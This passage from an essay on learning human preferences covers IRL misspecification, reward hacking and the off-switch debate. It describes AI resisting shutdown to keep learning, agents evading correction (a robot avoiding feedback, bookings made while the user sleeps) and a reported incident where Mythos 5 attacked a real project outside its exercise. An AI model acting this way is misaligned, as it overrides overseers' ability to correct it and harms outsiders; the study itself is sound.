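Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to treat the person's action as a deliberate message. The robot imagines a person who is trying to guide a simple IRL robot, and who expects that robot to respond a little unpredictably. With a prior of 1/4 and a moderate amount of randomness, the simple robot would answer a side block with another side block 40 per cent of the time. It would answer a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1, which gives the imagined person these expected rewards:

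| Shape the person wants | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape does better by starting on top, because the simple robot is then less likely to go wrong. Only someone who wants the wide shape would start at the side, so the real robot can take a side block as a clear sign of the wide shape and add another side block, however unlikely it had thought that shape was.

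The two main conditions for this to work are that every goal has its own signal and that signalling does not reduce the reward, so that the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof also assumes that the person responds perfectly to differences in expected reward. If the prior is below 1/3, these differences become exponentially small as the imagined robot becomes less random.

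Real people may not be signalling. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and everyone builds as if alone. The ordinary IRL robot builds the wrong shape for that quarter. The robot that looks for signals builds the right shape for them, but it misreads the half of the other group who happen to start at the side, so it builds the wrong shape for 37.5 per cent of people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the signal-reading robot still gives people more control, because its response depends more on what they do. A person who learned its convention could get either shape.

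### Preferences that differ only in new conditions

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that inverse reinforcement learning based on noisy rationality can rank all policies correctly if its assumptions are right, but only for the environment in which the person acted. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to identify even the best policy under any of the standard behavioural models.

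Two hypothetical travellers must choose between a tight connection and a later, safer flight. One is travelling for pleasure, and the other has to reach a wedding. The safer flight is worth 0.5 to each of them.

| | Catching the connection | Missing it | Average if half succeed | Average if a fifth succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidaymaker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Wedding guest | 24 | −20 | 2 | −11.2 |

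At an airport where half of tight connections succeed, the two travellers make the same choices, so an assistant could watch them there for years without telling their utility functions apart. At an airport where a fifth succeed, the holidaymaker should still take the tight connection, but the wedding guest should not. An assistant that had mistakenly given the guest the holidaymaker's utility function would choose the tight connection, and the guest would probably miss the wedding.

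Observing people in both airports would resolve this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. It measures how informative an environment is by how much a small change in the reward would alter the person's behaviour there. If a change would not affect behaviour, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it.

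Their algorithm first requests demonstrations in every available environment in turn, then chooses the environment where it has most left to learn. The loss from using the inferred reward falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and in their experiments the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The method requires designers to know the relevant features and be able to change the environment. A robotics laboratory can easily alter the weight of an object, but a travel company would have to find bookings made under different conditions.

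### Measuring the damage from a wrong behavioural model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a nearly correct behavioural model is enough to infer a nearly correct reward function. They can't measure the error in the inferred function by subtracting one reward function from the other, because doubling every reward produces a large difference but changes no decision, while two functions with tiny rewards can be numerically close and lead to opposite decisions.

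They use a measure called the STARC distance. It first replaces each reward function with the smallest one that gives the same comparisons between policies, apart from scale, and then scales the result to length 1. The distance between reward functions R₁ and R₂ is half the straight-line distance between these standardised versions, s(R₁) and s(R₂):

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

For a single choice, standardising means subtracting the average and dividing the result by its length. Suppose three tickets are really worth 3, 2 and 1 to a traveller, and the assistant estimates 3, 1 and 2. Subtracting the averages gives (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), each with length √2. After scaling, they are 1 apart, and the STARC distance is half that, 0.5. The assistant ranks the best ticket correctly but reverses the other two, which would matter if the best ticket sold out.

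A distance of 0 means that two utility functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A function that treats every policy as equally good is 0.5 away from any function that does not, so an estimate with an error of 0.5 is as far from the truth as having no information. If the distance is small, an agent that follows the estimate is guaranteed to lose little compared with the gap between the best and worst policies.

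Some wrong assumptions about behaviour do no harm by this measure, such as using the wrong β when people are noisily rational. Skalse and Abate (2023) add that an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality correctly identifies the best actions as long as people take those actions most often, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. An algorithm that assumes people never make mistakes doesn't have this guarantee.

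### Wrong discount rates and transition models

A small error in the assumed discount factor can be much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if it differs even slightly from the person's real one, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred utility function.

Suppose a person can go directly from a start to an end or stop at a midpoint, and two reward functions are identical except that one pays 90 more for reaching the midpoint and 100 less for the step after it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. An algorithm that assumes 0.9 cannot distinguish the functions and might return either. If the person's discount factor is really 0.95, the midpoint route is worth 5 less under the altered function, which could be enough to change the best route. Altering the rewards by 90,000 and 100,000 instead would increase the gap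 to 5,000, so even a tiny mistake about discounting can have a large effect.

A similar theorem covers mistakes about what actions lead to. For example, a robot on a slippery grid that tries to move right might go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so behaviour on the slippery grid does not distinguish them. On a dry grid, where the robot always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it. An algorithm that confused the two kinds of grid could infer the reverse of what the person wanted.

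These are worst-case results, and a single pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee. Few people have preferences made up of enormous rewards and penalties that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that designers might avoid the problem by excluding such functions, but designers would have to be sure they had not excluded the true one. Villin and colleagues find a milder effect when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the agent learns from several environments. If the person is slightly less rational than the algorithm assumes, the extra loss is proportional to how far the person falls short.

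*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a study in which Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The theorems are therefore good reason for designers to distrust an unchecked estimate, but they don't show that a typical estimate is useless.

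### People who change their minds

Most IRL algorithms assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step. Psychological experiments fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t). This makes the immediate future loom especially large. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

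−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, they face the effort immediately and the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that IRL generally cannot learn enough about such a person's reward function to identify the best policy, even from a complete record of how they behave. They also point out that "best" has become ambiguous, because the person's judgement depends on when they make it.

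People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human mistakes assume a fixed pattern of behaviour. If a traveller tries a new airport and hates it, an algorithm that assumes fixed behaviour would count the trip as evidence that they like it, even though going there once reveals little about their preferences.

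An algorithm should ideally learn what people want and how they make mistakes at the same time, but the same behaviour can fit different combinations of the two. A traveller who books short journeys might love them and choose well, or hate them and always choose badly. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm cannot reliably separate preferences from mistakes using only one set of behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. It also needs a further assumption or another kind of evidence.

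### A wrong view of the options people had

An algorithm can infer the wrong preference from a choice if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they do not notice a cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

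More observations can make this worse. Suppose a booking website shows a traveller only a 250 fare, but the assistant assumes the traveller could also see an otherwise identical 100 fare. The assistant considers two possibilities, that the traveller loses or gains 1 unit of utility for every 100 spent. With β at 1, it expects a traveller who dislikes spending to choose the 250 fare 18 per cent of the time, and one who likes spending to choose it 82 per cent of the time. Each booking therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong conclusion, that the traveller likes spending, by about 4.5, and five bookings multiply them by roughly 1,800.

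Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this mistake in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred their preferences by assuming they had chosen from a different set of routes. The table shows the robot's average regret, which is the reward it lost compared with a robot that used the right set. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

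| Which set contains the best route | How the robot's set differs from the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | It leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Both | It includes extra routes | −0.04 |
| Both | It leaves out some and includes others | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's | It includes extra routes | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's | It leaves out some and includes others | 2.059 |

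In the last case, the largest regret was 24.7. The person had only poor routes to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot's set of routes left out the worse ones and included better ones, so the person's route could be the worst in the set. The robot then inferred that the person wanted to spend a long time walking through lava.

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so a wrong set often changed the robot's beliefs without affecting its behaviour. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, which makes the harmful combinations less likely. They also recommend that a robot revert to safe behaviour if a person does something it thought impossible. But in the peanut example, the robot's list is already too long and nothing the shopper does looks impossible, so the robot would have to ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper bag.

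### How optimisation turns small errors into large losses

A learned utility function can be accurate for almost every option and still be dangerous to maximise. Suppose ordinary tickets are worth between 0 and 4 to a traveller, and an assistant estimates them all exactly. One ticket in 10,000 comes from a fraudulent reseller and is worth −95, but the assistant estimates it at 5. The average error over all tickets is only 0.01, yet if the assistant picks the ticket with the highest estimate, it will pick the fraudulent one.

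The assistant collects random offers and books the one with the highest estimate. It chooses a fraudulent ticket whenever the offers include one.

| Offers compared | Chance of booking a fraudulent ticket | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −5.4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −58.6 |

A little searching helps because it finds better ordinary tickets, but more searching mainly finds tickets that the learned function overrates. The function is the same in every row, so its average accuracy can't be used to predict when the results will get worse.

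This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim for it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in small simulated environments. They generated pairs of random reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true goal, and blended it with the other to make proxies at different distances from that goal. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward was lower at full optimisation than at some earlier point. Because the reward functions were random, this figure does not estimate how often functions learned from people would fail.

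Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction can increase the proxy while reducing the true reward. They use this to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the decline.

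Language model developers face the same problem with reward models, learned functions that score a system's answers. They commonly test a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this test can mislead when its answers differ from those the trained system produces. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy correlates only weakly and positively with the performance of the system trained with it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), excessive optimisation also causes problems when developers train directly on people's comparisons or use a score only to select among finished answers.

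### Which errors more data would cure

More data would reduce errors caused by chance, such as inferring the wrong preference because a traveller clicked on the wrong fare in two of their first three bookings. It might also reduce the other errors, depending on where the data comes from.

| Source of error | More data of the same kind | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| One action fits several goals | Helps if the goals lead to different behaviour over time | Further observations, or deliberate signals |
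| Preferences differ only in new conditions | Does not help | Observations from different environments |
| Wrong behavioural model | Need not help | A better model, or evidence other than behaviour |
| Wrong view of the options | Can make the error worse | Asking what the person could see |
| Rare errors that optimisation finds | Helps slowly | Judgements of the options the agent would choose |

In the ticket example, people would have to judge an average of 10,000 random tickets to find one fraudulent ticket. They would find the problem much sooner by checking the tickets the assistant ranked highest.

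Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much a system can gain from people's comparisons of its answers. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people make M comparisons, the most the system can gain over choosing answers without any information is

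gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K limits how far training may move the system from its original behaviour, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to any one question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no evidence that any other answer is better than average, so the system can do no better than choose the best of those 2M. The best score in a sample rises very slowly as the sample grows. With σ and p both equal to 1 and a large K, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 and a million allow at most 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38 per cent.

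Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. They recommend letting K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, because optimising harder than that risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

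The most troublesome errors for an agent that relies on uncertainty are those that make it more confident as they get worse. The assistant that misjudged the available fares would be almost certain after five bookings that its traveller enjoyed paying more, so it would see little reason to ask, although a single question could have corrected the mistake.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

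Describing these as errors assumes that people have a true utility function that the agent could, in principle, get right. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) rejects this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function has to rank every outcome, but if Berlin is right, some outcomes that involve conflicting values have no correct ranking, and more information about a person would not reveal one.

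Spizzirri gives the example of content moderation, which has to balance freedom of expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. A designer could keep a separate score for each value and leave some outcomes unranked. But the system must still remove a post or leave it up. Spizzirri argues that it will have to use some implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, which would not be practical for a large platform.

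He also objects to treating choices as evidence of what people value. Someone may choose an option out of conviction, on a whim, to fit in or because they misunderstood it, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case. Values can also change meaning as AI systems spread. An assistant that learned to obtain its user's consent might later become so trusted that the user agrees to things they would once have refused. The user's explicit approval would then no longer show that they had decided freely.

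An approximate utility function can still guide narrow choices without settling these questions. Suppose a traveller has no exact exchange rate between time and money, but would never value an hour at less than 20 or more than 100. If a three-hour journey costs 260 and a six-hour journey costs 250, the faster ticket is better at every rate in that range, since it saves three hours for 10. If the faster ticket costs 350, each hour saved costs about 33, which falls within the range, so the range does not determine which ticket is better. An assistant could buy the faster ticket in the first case and ask the traveller in the second.

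Skalse and Abate support this reply in their study of partial identifiability, where they emphasise that how accurate an inferred reward function needs to be depends on its use. An agent does not need to identify a person's entire reward function to make a decision if every function that fits the evidence leads to the same choice. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring.

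The reply becomes weaker as an agent's choices become broader. Comparing two tickets requires only a rough idea of what an hour is worth, but planning someone's career would require trade-offs between income, family, health and ambition that the person may never have settled. The gym member wants to exercise when buying the membership but prefers to go home when it is time to use it, so an assistant deciding whether to renew the membership has to choose which preference to serve.

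## Whether predicted disapproval gives the agent a new reason to change course

An agent that suspects its learned utility function is wrong could check each plan by predicting whether the people concerned would object. Christiano's proposal depends on such predictions. But the agent has to base these predictions on its own beliefs about people, and if it used the same beliefs to choose the plan, it is unclear what the check could add.

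### A prediction is not new evidence

Suppose the travel assistant now allows that the traveller may care about the passport scan. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the traveller not minding, in which case ticket B is better than ticket A by 1.5 units of utility. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to the traveller minding so much that B is worse than A by 10 units.

Suppose also that a traveller who minds would object to the booking 90 per cent of the time, and that one who doesn't mind would object 10 per cent of the time, perhaps after misreading the message. The assistant can then work out how likely an objection is:

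0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the traveller actually objected, the probability that they mind would rise from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. If they raised no objection, it would fall to 0.03/0.66, or about 0.045. Averaged over the two reactions, the probability is the same as before:

0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.045 ≈ 0.3

An agent that expects new evidence to push its opinion in a particular direction should already have moved it that way. Bayesians call this conservation of expected evidence, and it holds for any beliefs that obey the rules of probability. The assistant derived the 34 per cent chance of an objection from the 30 per cent chance that the traveller minds, so it can't use the forecast as a reason to raise the 30 per cent. If it treated the forecast as a real objection, it would raise its estimate that the traveller minds from 30 to 79 per cent without having heard from the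 traveller.

### What full uncertainty already recommends

An assistant that plans with the single most likely utility function assumes that the traveller doesn't mind, so it buys ticket B. An assistant that plans with both possibilities compares the tickets on average:

0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.95

The agent buys ticket A without separately predicting objections. If it can ask the traveller first, with a penalty of 0.5 for the interruption, it can buy B if they agree and A if they refuse.

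| How the assistant decides | What it does | Average result compared with buying A |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the most likely utility function | Buys B | −1.95 |
| Averages over both possibilities | Buys A | 0 |
| Averages over both and can ask | Asks first | 0.55 |

The best choice depends on p, the probability that the traveller minds. Asking loses 0.5 but avoids an expected loss of 10p from buying B immediately, so it is better than buying B when p is above 5 per cent. Asking is better than buying A when 1.5(1 − p) is more than 0.5, which means p is below two-thirds. If the assistant cannot ask, it should switch from B to A once p passes about 13 per cent.

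Christiano wrote that an agent could deviate from its estimate if it predicts that users would object. If "predicts" means that an objection is more likely than not, the assistant would go ahead with B at p = 0.3 and lose 1.95 on average. A 13 per cent chance of a strong objection is enough to justify departing from the estimate, so the agent has to weigh both how likely people are to object and how strongly. Christiano's decision rule does this, since it averages the ratings the overseer might give.

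These figures assume that the traveller always answers correctly. If they answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth only about 0.15 more than buying A, and at 20 per cent it is worth 0.26 less. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an uncertain agent might not defer to people, either because it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences by doing so or because it might not value learning.

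### When the prediction does add something

A predicted objection can change the decision if the agent plans with a point estimate of the user's utility function. A booking system might compare thousands of tickets using one utility function, because using every plausible function would take too long, and then check only the winning ticket for likely objections. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the user would object to that ticket, the check takes into account a risk that the planner ignored.

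*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that uses machine learning to estimate a human's utilities from a signal. Like earlier work, it finds that a robot with a point estimate won't defer to a fallible human. The paper therefore advises against building AI systems on machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

Christiano describes a delivery robot that would go out of its way to avoid feedback. The robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to its user wanting an item delivered to their home and 40 per cent to their office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would redirect the robot if they saw it heading for the wrong place.

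A robot that plans with only the most likely utility function assigns 1 to a home delivery and 0 to an office delivery. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40 per cent chance that the user will send it to the office. The robot would therefore take a detour that lowered its utility by up to 0.4 to stay out of sight. A robot that planned with both possible utility functions would give up as much as 0.4 to be seen, because the user's reaction would raise its chance of a correct delivery from 60 to 100 per cent.

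Christiano offers two solutions. The robot can treat the user's true preferences as an unknown fact that it will learn more about, which gives it the same reason to seek feedback as the machine in an assistance game. Or it can easily predict what the user would say about a robot that avoids them to escape correction, and use that prediction. He finds the first more intuitively appealing, but thinks the second is much easier to adapt to a machine with limited memory and computing power.

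A predicted objection also helps if it draws on evidence that the planner lacks. Suppose the planner assigns a 2 per cent probability to the traveller minding the scan, so it would buy B without asking. A separate model, trained on complaints from other customers, flags 80 per cent of the bookings that a traveller would mind and 10 per cent of those they wouldn't. A flag is eight times as likely if the traveller minds than if they don't, so it raises the probability from 2 to 14 per cent, and the assistant should now ask before buying.

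Designers could in principle also give the complaints to the planner, which would make a separate prediction of disapproval redundant. But they may not know how to turn such evidence, or what a language model has read about identity theft, into a weight in the planner's utility function.

An objection can also matter for its own sake, apart from what it reveals about the ticket. Suppose the assistant is certain that the traveller doesn't mind the scan, but knows that sending the document without permission would annoy them, which lowers the value of doing so by 1. Buying B immediately is then worth 0.5 more than buying A, while asking first is worth 1 more than buying A, so the assistant asks even though it knows what the answer will be.

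A designer who favours assistance games could get the same behaviour by including consent among the things a person may value. An approval-directed agent may not need consent listed separately, because it predicts the traveller's opinion of the whole action, including whether the assistant asked permission. Either agent has to know that the traveller cares about being asked.

### Errors that both models share

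A check for objections is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose the planner recommends 10,000 bookings, of which 100 would harm the traveller, and each check catches 90 per cent of the harmful bookings it can recognise. The table compares checks that err independently with checks that all fail to recognise the same half of the harmful bookings.

| Number of checks | Harmful bookings missed if errors are independent | Harmful bookings missed with a shared blind spot |
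|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 50.05 |

Adding checks soon stops helping when they all share a blind spot. If that blind spot covered every harmful booking, the checks would catch none of them.

Models are likely to share errors if they learn from the same data under the same assumptions. In the previous section, an assistant was wrong about which fares the traveller could see, and so became almost certain that the traveller enjoyed paying more. An approval model fitted to the same bookings, with the same assumption about the fares, would predict that the traveller would be delighted with an expensive ticket, so it would not catch the assistant's error.

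Agreement between the two models can also make the assistant overconfident. In the complaints model example, the absence of a flag should reduce the planner's 2 per cent estimate to about 0.5 per cent. But if the complaints model has never seen a complaint about documents and cannot recognise the problem, the absence of a flag is not evidence that the booking is safe, and the estimate should stay at 2 per cent. An assistant that lowered it anyway would underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

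Designers can reduce the overlap by training the approval model on a different kind of evidence, such as complaints, direct ratings or answers to questions. They can also count how often the planner and the approval model both missed the problem in past bookings that people objected to. If the approval model misses 10 per cent of harmful bookings overall but 55 per cent of those that the planner recommends, it offers much less protection than its overall accuracy suggests.

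### Whether deference outlasts learning

If an agent asks people only because it is uncertain, it will ask less as it learns. Suppose the travel assistant asks about the passport scan and the traveller agrees. With the earlier error rate of 10 per cent, the probability that the traveller minds falls to about 4.5 per cent. For the next booking of this kind, buying B at once is worth 0.98 more than buying A, and asking first is worth 0.74 more, so the assistant stops asking after a single yes.

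This is convenient if the assistant has correctly learned why the traveller agreed. But the traveller may have agreed because the first reseller was a well-known company. If the assistant's model treats all resellers alike, the assistant will send the next scan without asking, even if that reseller is fraudulent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot's incentive to wait in the off-switch game falls to zero as its uncertainty disappears. For example, if the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and the human never makes mistakes, the incentive is 0.79 when the standard deviation is 4, 0.17 when it is 2, and less than 0.01 when it is 1.

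Wängberg and colleagues point out that a machine may be faster and more rational than a person but know less about what the person wants. As the machine learns these preferences, the person loses the advantage of knowing them better but remains slower and more prone to error.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggests that it may be acceptable for an AI to stop deferring to people if it has learned their preferences perfectly. The problem of fully updated deference concerns an AI that has learned all it can and is still wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI raised it as an objection to the assistance games developed by Stuart Russell's group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute and reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

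In one example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI then rules out blue paperclips but can't tell which of the other two people want. If it guesses, it expects to achieve half of the possible value. If people would achieve more than half once the AI was off, it does better by letting them switch it off.

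The argument for deference gets stronger as the AI becomes more uncertain about which goal is right. If n goals are equally likely and pursuing the wrong one achieves nothing, a guess achieves on average only 1/n of the possible value. With a million possible goals, deferring to people is better than guessing even if they would achieve only slightly more than a millionth of what the AI thinks possible.

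MIRI's objection is that the AI has another option. It can refuse to be switched off, find out which goal is right and then pursue it. Let h be the fraction of the possible value that people would achieve by themselves, and let k be the fraction lost while the AI learns. The AI prefers to be switched off only if

h > 1/n and h > 1 − k

Raising n, the number of possible goals, makes the AI more likely to prefer being switched off to guessing, but doesn't affect whether it prefers being switched off to learning. If there are two possible goals, people would achieve 60 per cent of the value without the AI, and learning would reduce the value by 10 per cent, the AI would rather be switched off than guess, but would rather stay on and learn than be switched off. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason from the start to protect itself against being switched off.

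In this example, the AI can ask people for their favourite colour, believe the answer and still cause harm by filling the universe with paperclips, which nobody wants. It was never uncertain about whether paperclips were the right goal, just as the travel assistant was originally uncertain about prices and hours but not about the passport scan.

Russell replies that the example depends on a bad prior. An AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He proposes starting with a weak prior that spreads probability widely. He also argues that continuing to observe is an action. If observing could do any harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to let people veto it.

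Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximises the average of the remaining utility functions. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule people currently know how to state. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that could safely run things by itself, rather than one that people could correct, and if its designers had left out a line of code, it would not let them put it back.

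*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Russell thinks a small error would be tolerable. If the AI maximised a function 0.1 per cent different from the true one, and people received at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

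That is true if the 0.1 per cent measures the value people lose. But as in the example of the fraudulent tickets, a function can be very accurate on average and still cause a large loss when an agent maximises it. Russell's argument therefore depends on a learning method that is accurate about the options the AI would choose, which is much harder to guarantee.

Defenders of assistance games also reply that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. Suppose the AI's hypotheses include the true utility function and its beliefs are well founded. If it refuses to be switched off because it expects to do better for people than they would do for themselves, it is probably right, and switching it off would make them worse off. On this view, the real dangers are hypotheses that omit the true utility function and competitive pressure to build AI systems that act effectively but reason badly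 about what they don't know.

In a comment on this reply, Christiano agrees that uncertainty about utility doesn't keep an AI open to correction once it has used all the evidence. Many researchers wanted a correctable AI because they expected designers to get the prior wrong, so an argument that assumes a good prior doesn't meet their need. He therefore regards fully updated deference as a good argument that relying on uncertainty cannot, in the long run, avoid the basic difficulties of learning what people value.

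He also sees some grounds for optimism. It may be a long time before an AI has learned everything it can, and Russell hopes that cognitive science can improve models of human behaviour quickly enough to stay ahead of AI until then. Christiano thinks an AI could plausibly learn people's preferences about correction well enough that the problem wouldn't matter much.

A machine that has learned a person's preferences may also have reason to defer if the person knows facts that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's utility function might still choose an action that the person knows to be disastrous. For example, the traveller may have heard this morning that the reseller is under investigation. An assistant that recognised it might be missing such a fact would have a reason to ask, even if it knew exactly how much the traveller valued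 money, time and privacy.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) includes this kind of self-doubt in his account of when an agent will resist oversight. He calls an agent's goal settled if the agent expects that an override would neither teach it anything about the goal nor correct its mistakes in pursuing it. For such an agent, the possibility of an override is only a drawback. The off-switch results show that an agent uncertain about its goal can have a reason to preserve the override.

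In the travel example, the expected value of the traveller's veto changes from negative to positive when the assistant is unsure enough that ticket B is better than ticket A. Suppose the traveller would wrongly veto 2 per cent of good bookings and would stop every bad one. An assistant that is certain B is better by 1.5 expects to lose 0.03 from the veto. An assistant that sees a 70 per cent chance that B is better by 1.5 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worse by 10 would choose A if there were no veto. With the veto, it can propose B and expect to gain about 1.03.

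### Whether approval-direction escapes the problem

The approval rule can lead an agent to ask permission or shut down even when it is certain of what its overseer wants, so it does not necessarily become less deferential as it learns.

In MIRI's objection, the AI has the extra option of refusing to stop so that it can study the overseer further. The overseer can rate this option too, and would probably rate it very low, having just reached for the off switch. Christiano considers an extreme case in which an AI could learn more about its user by taking apart the user's brain. The AI doesn't have to calculate the information's value, because it can easily predict that the user would disapprove.

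The agent can still be wrong about what the overseer would approve of. If it has learned everything it can and continues to believe the overseer would approve of disabling the off switch, it will disable the switch. Yudkowsky's point about the missing line of code applies to the approval model too.

The approval model has an easier task in one respect. To accept correction, the agent only has to predict correctly how the overseer would rate accepting it. An AI that maximises a fully learned utility function needs that function to be right about everything its actions affect. Most people who try to switch off a machine want it to stop, and this should be easier to learn than how they would value every possible future.

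Designers of an assistance game could narrow the gap by including a preference for machines that accept correction. The machine would then still have a reason to stop once it was no longer uncertain about anything else. But the designers would have to think of including this preference and give it enough weight. Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare would not be enough, because an agent can make an override less likely without harming anyone. A travel assistant could do this by making its riskier bookings while the traveller was asleep.

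Christiano concedes that approval-direction doesn't answer the philosophical question of how an agent could recognise that its own reasoning might be flawed and act cautiously for that reason. Instead, the overseer has to decide how far to trust the agent and how cautious it should be, and the agent will do too much if the overseer is too permissive.

### Predicting disapproval and acting on it

All of these arguments assume that an agent will take into account the objections it predicts. An approval-directed agent does so by definition, because it chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. Developers train language models both to answer questions and to complete tasks, but nothing guarantees that a model's answer to a question about an action will affect whether it takes that action.

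The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, investigated this after an incident in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to its assigned exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model described the project's maintainer as simulated.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. A model working on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

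After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed clear evidence of a gap. An overseer would normally disapprove of an action that harms an outsider, but judging that an action would cause such harm is not quite the same as predicting the overseer's rating.

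In many runs, the models may never have considered the question. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the models did raise the possibility, they often then said that the people or the surroundings were simulated.

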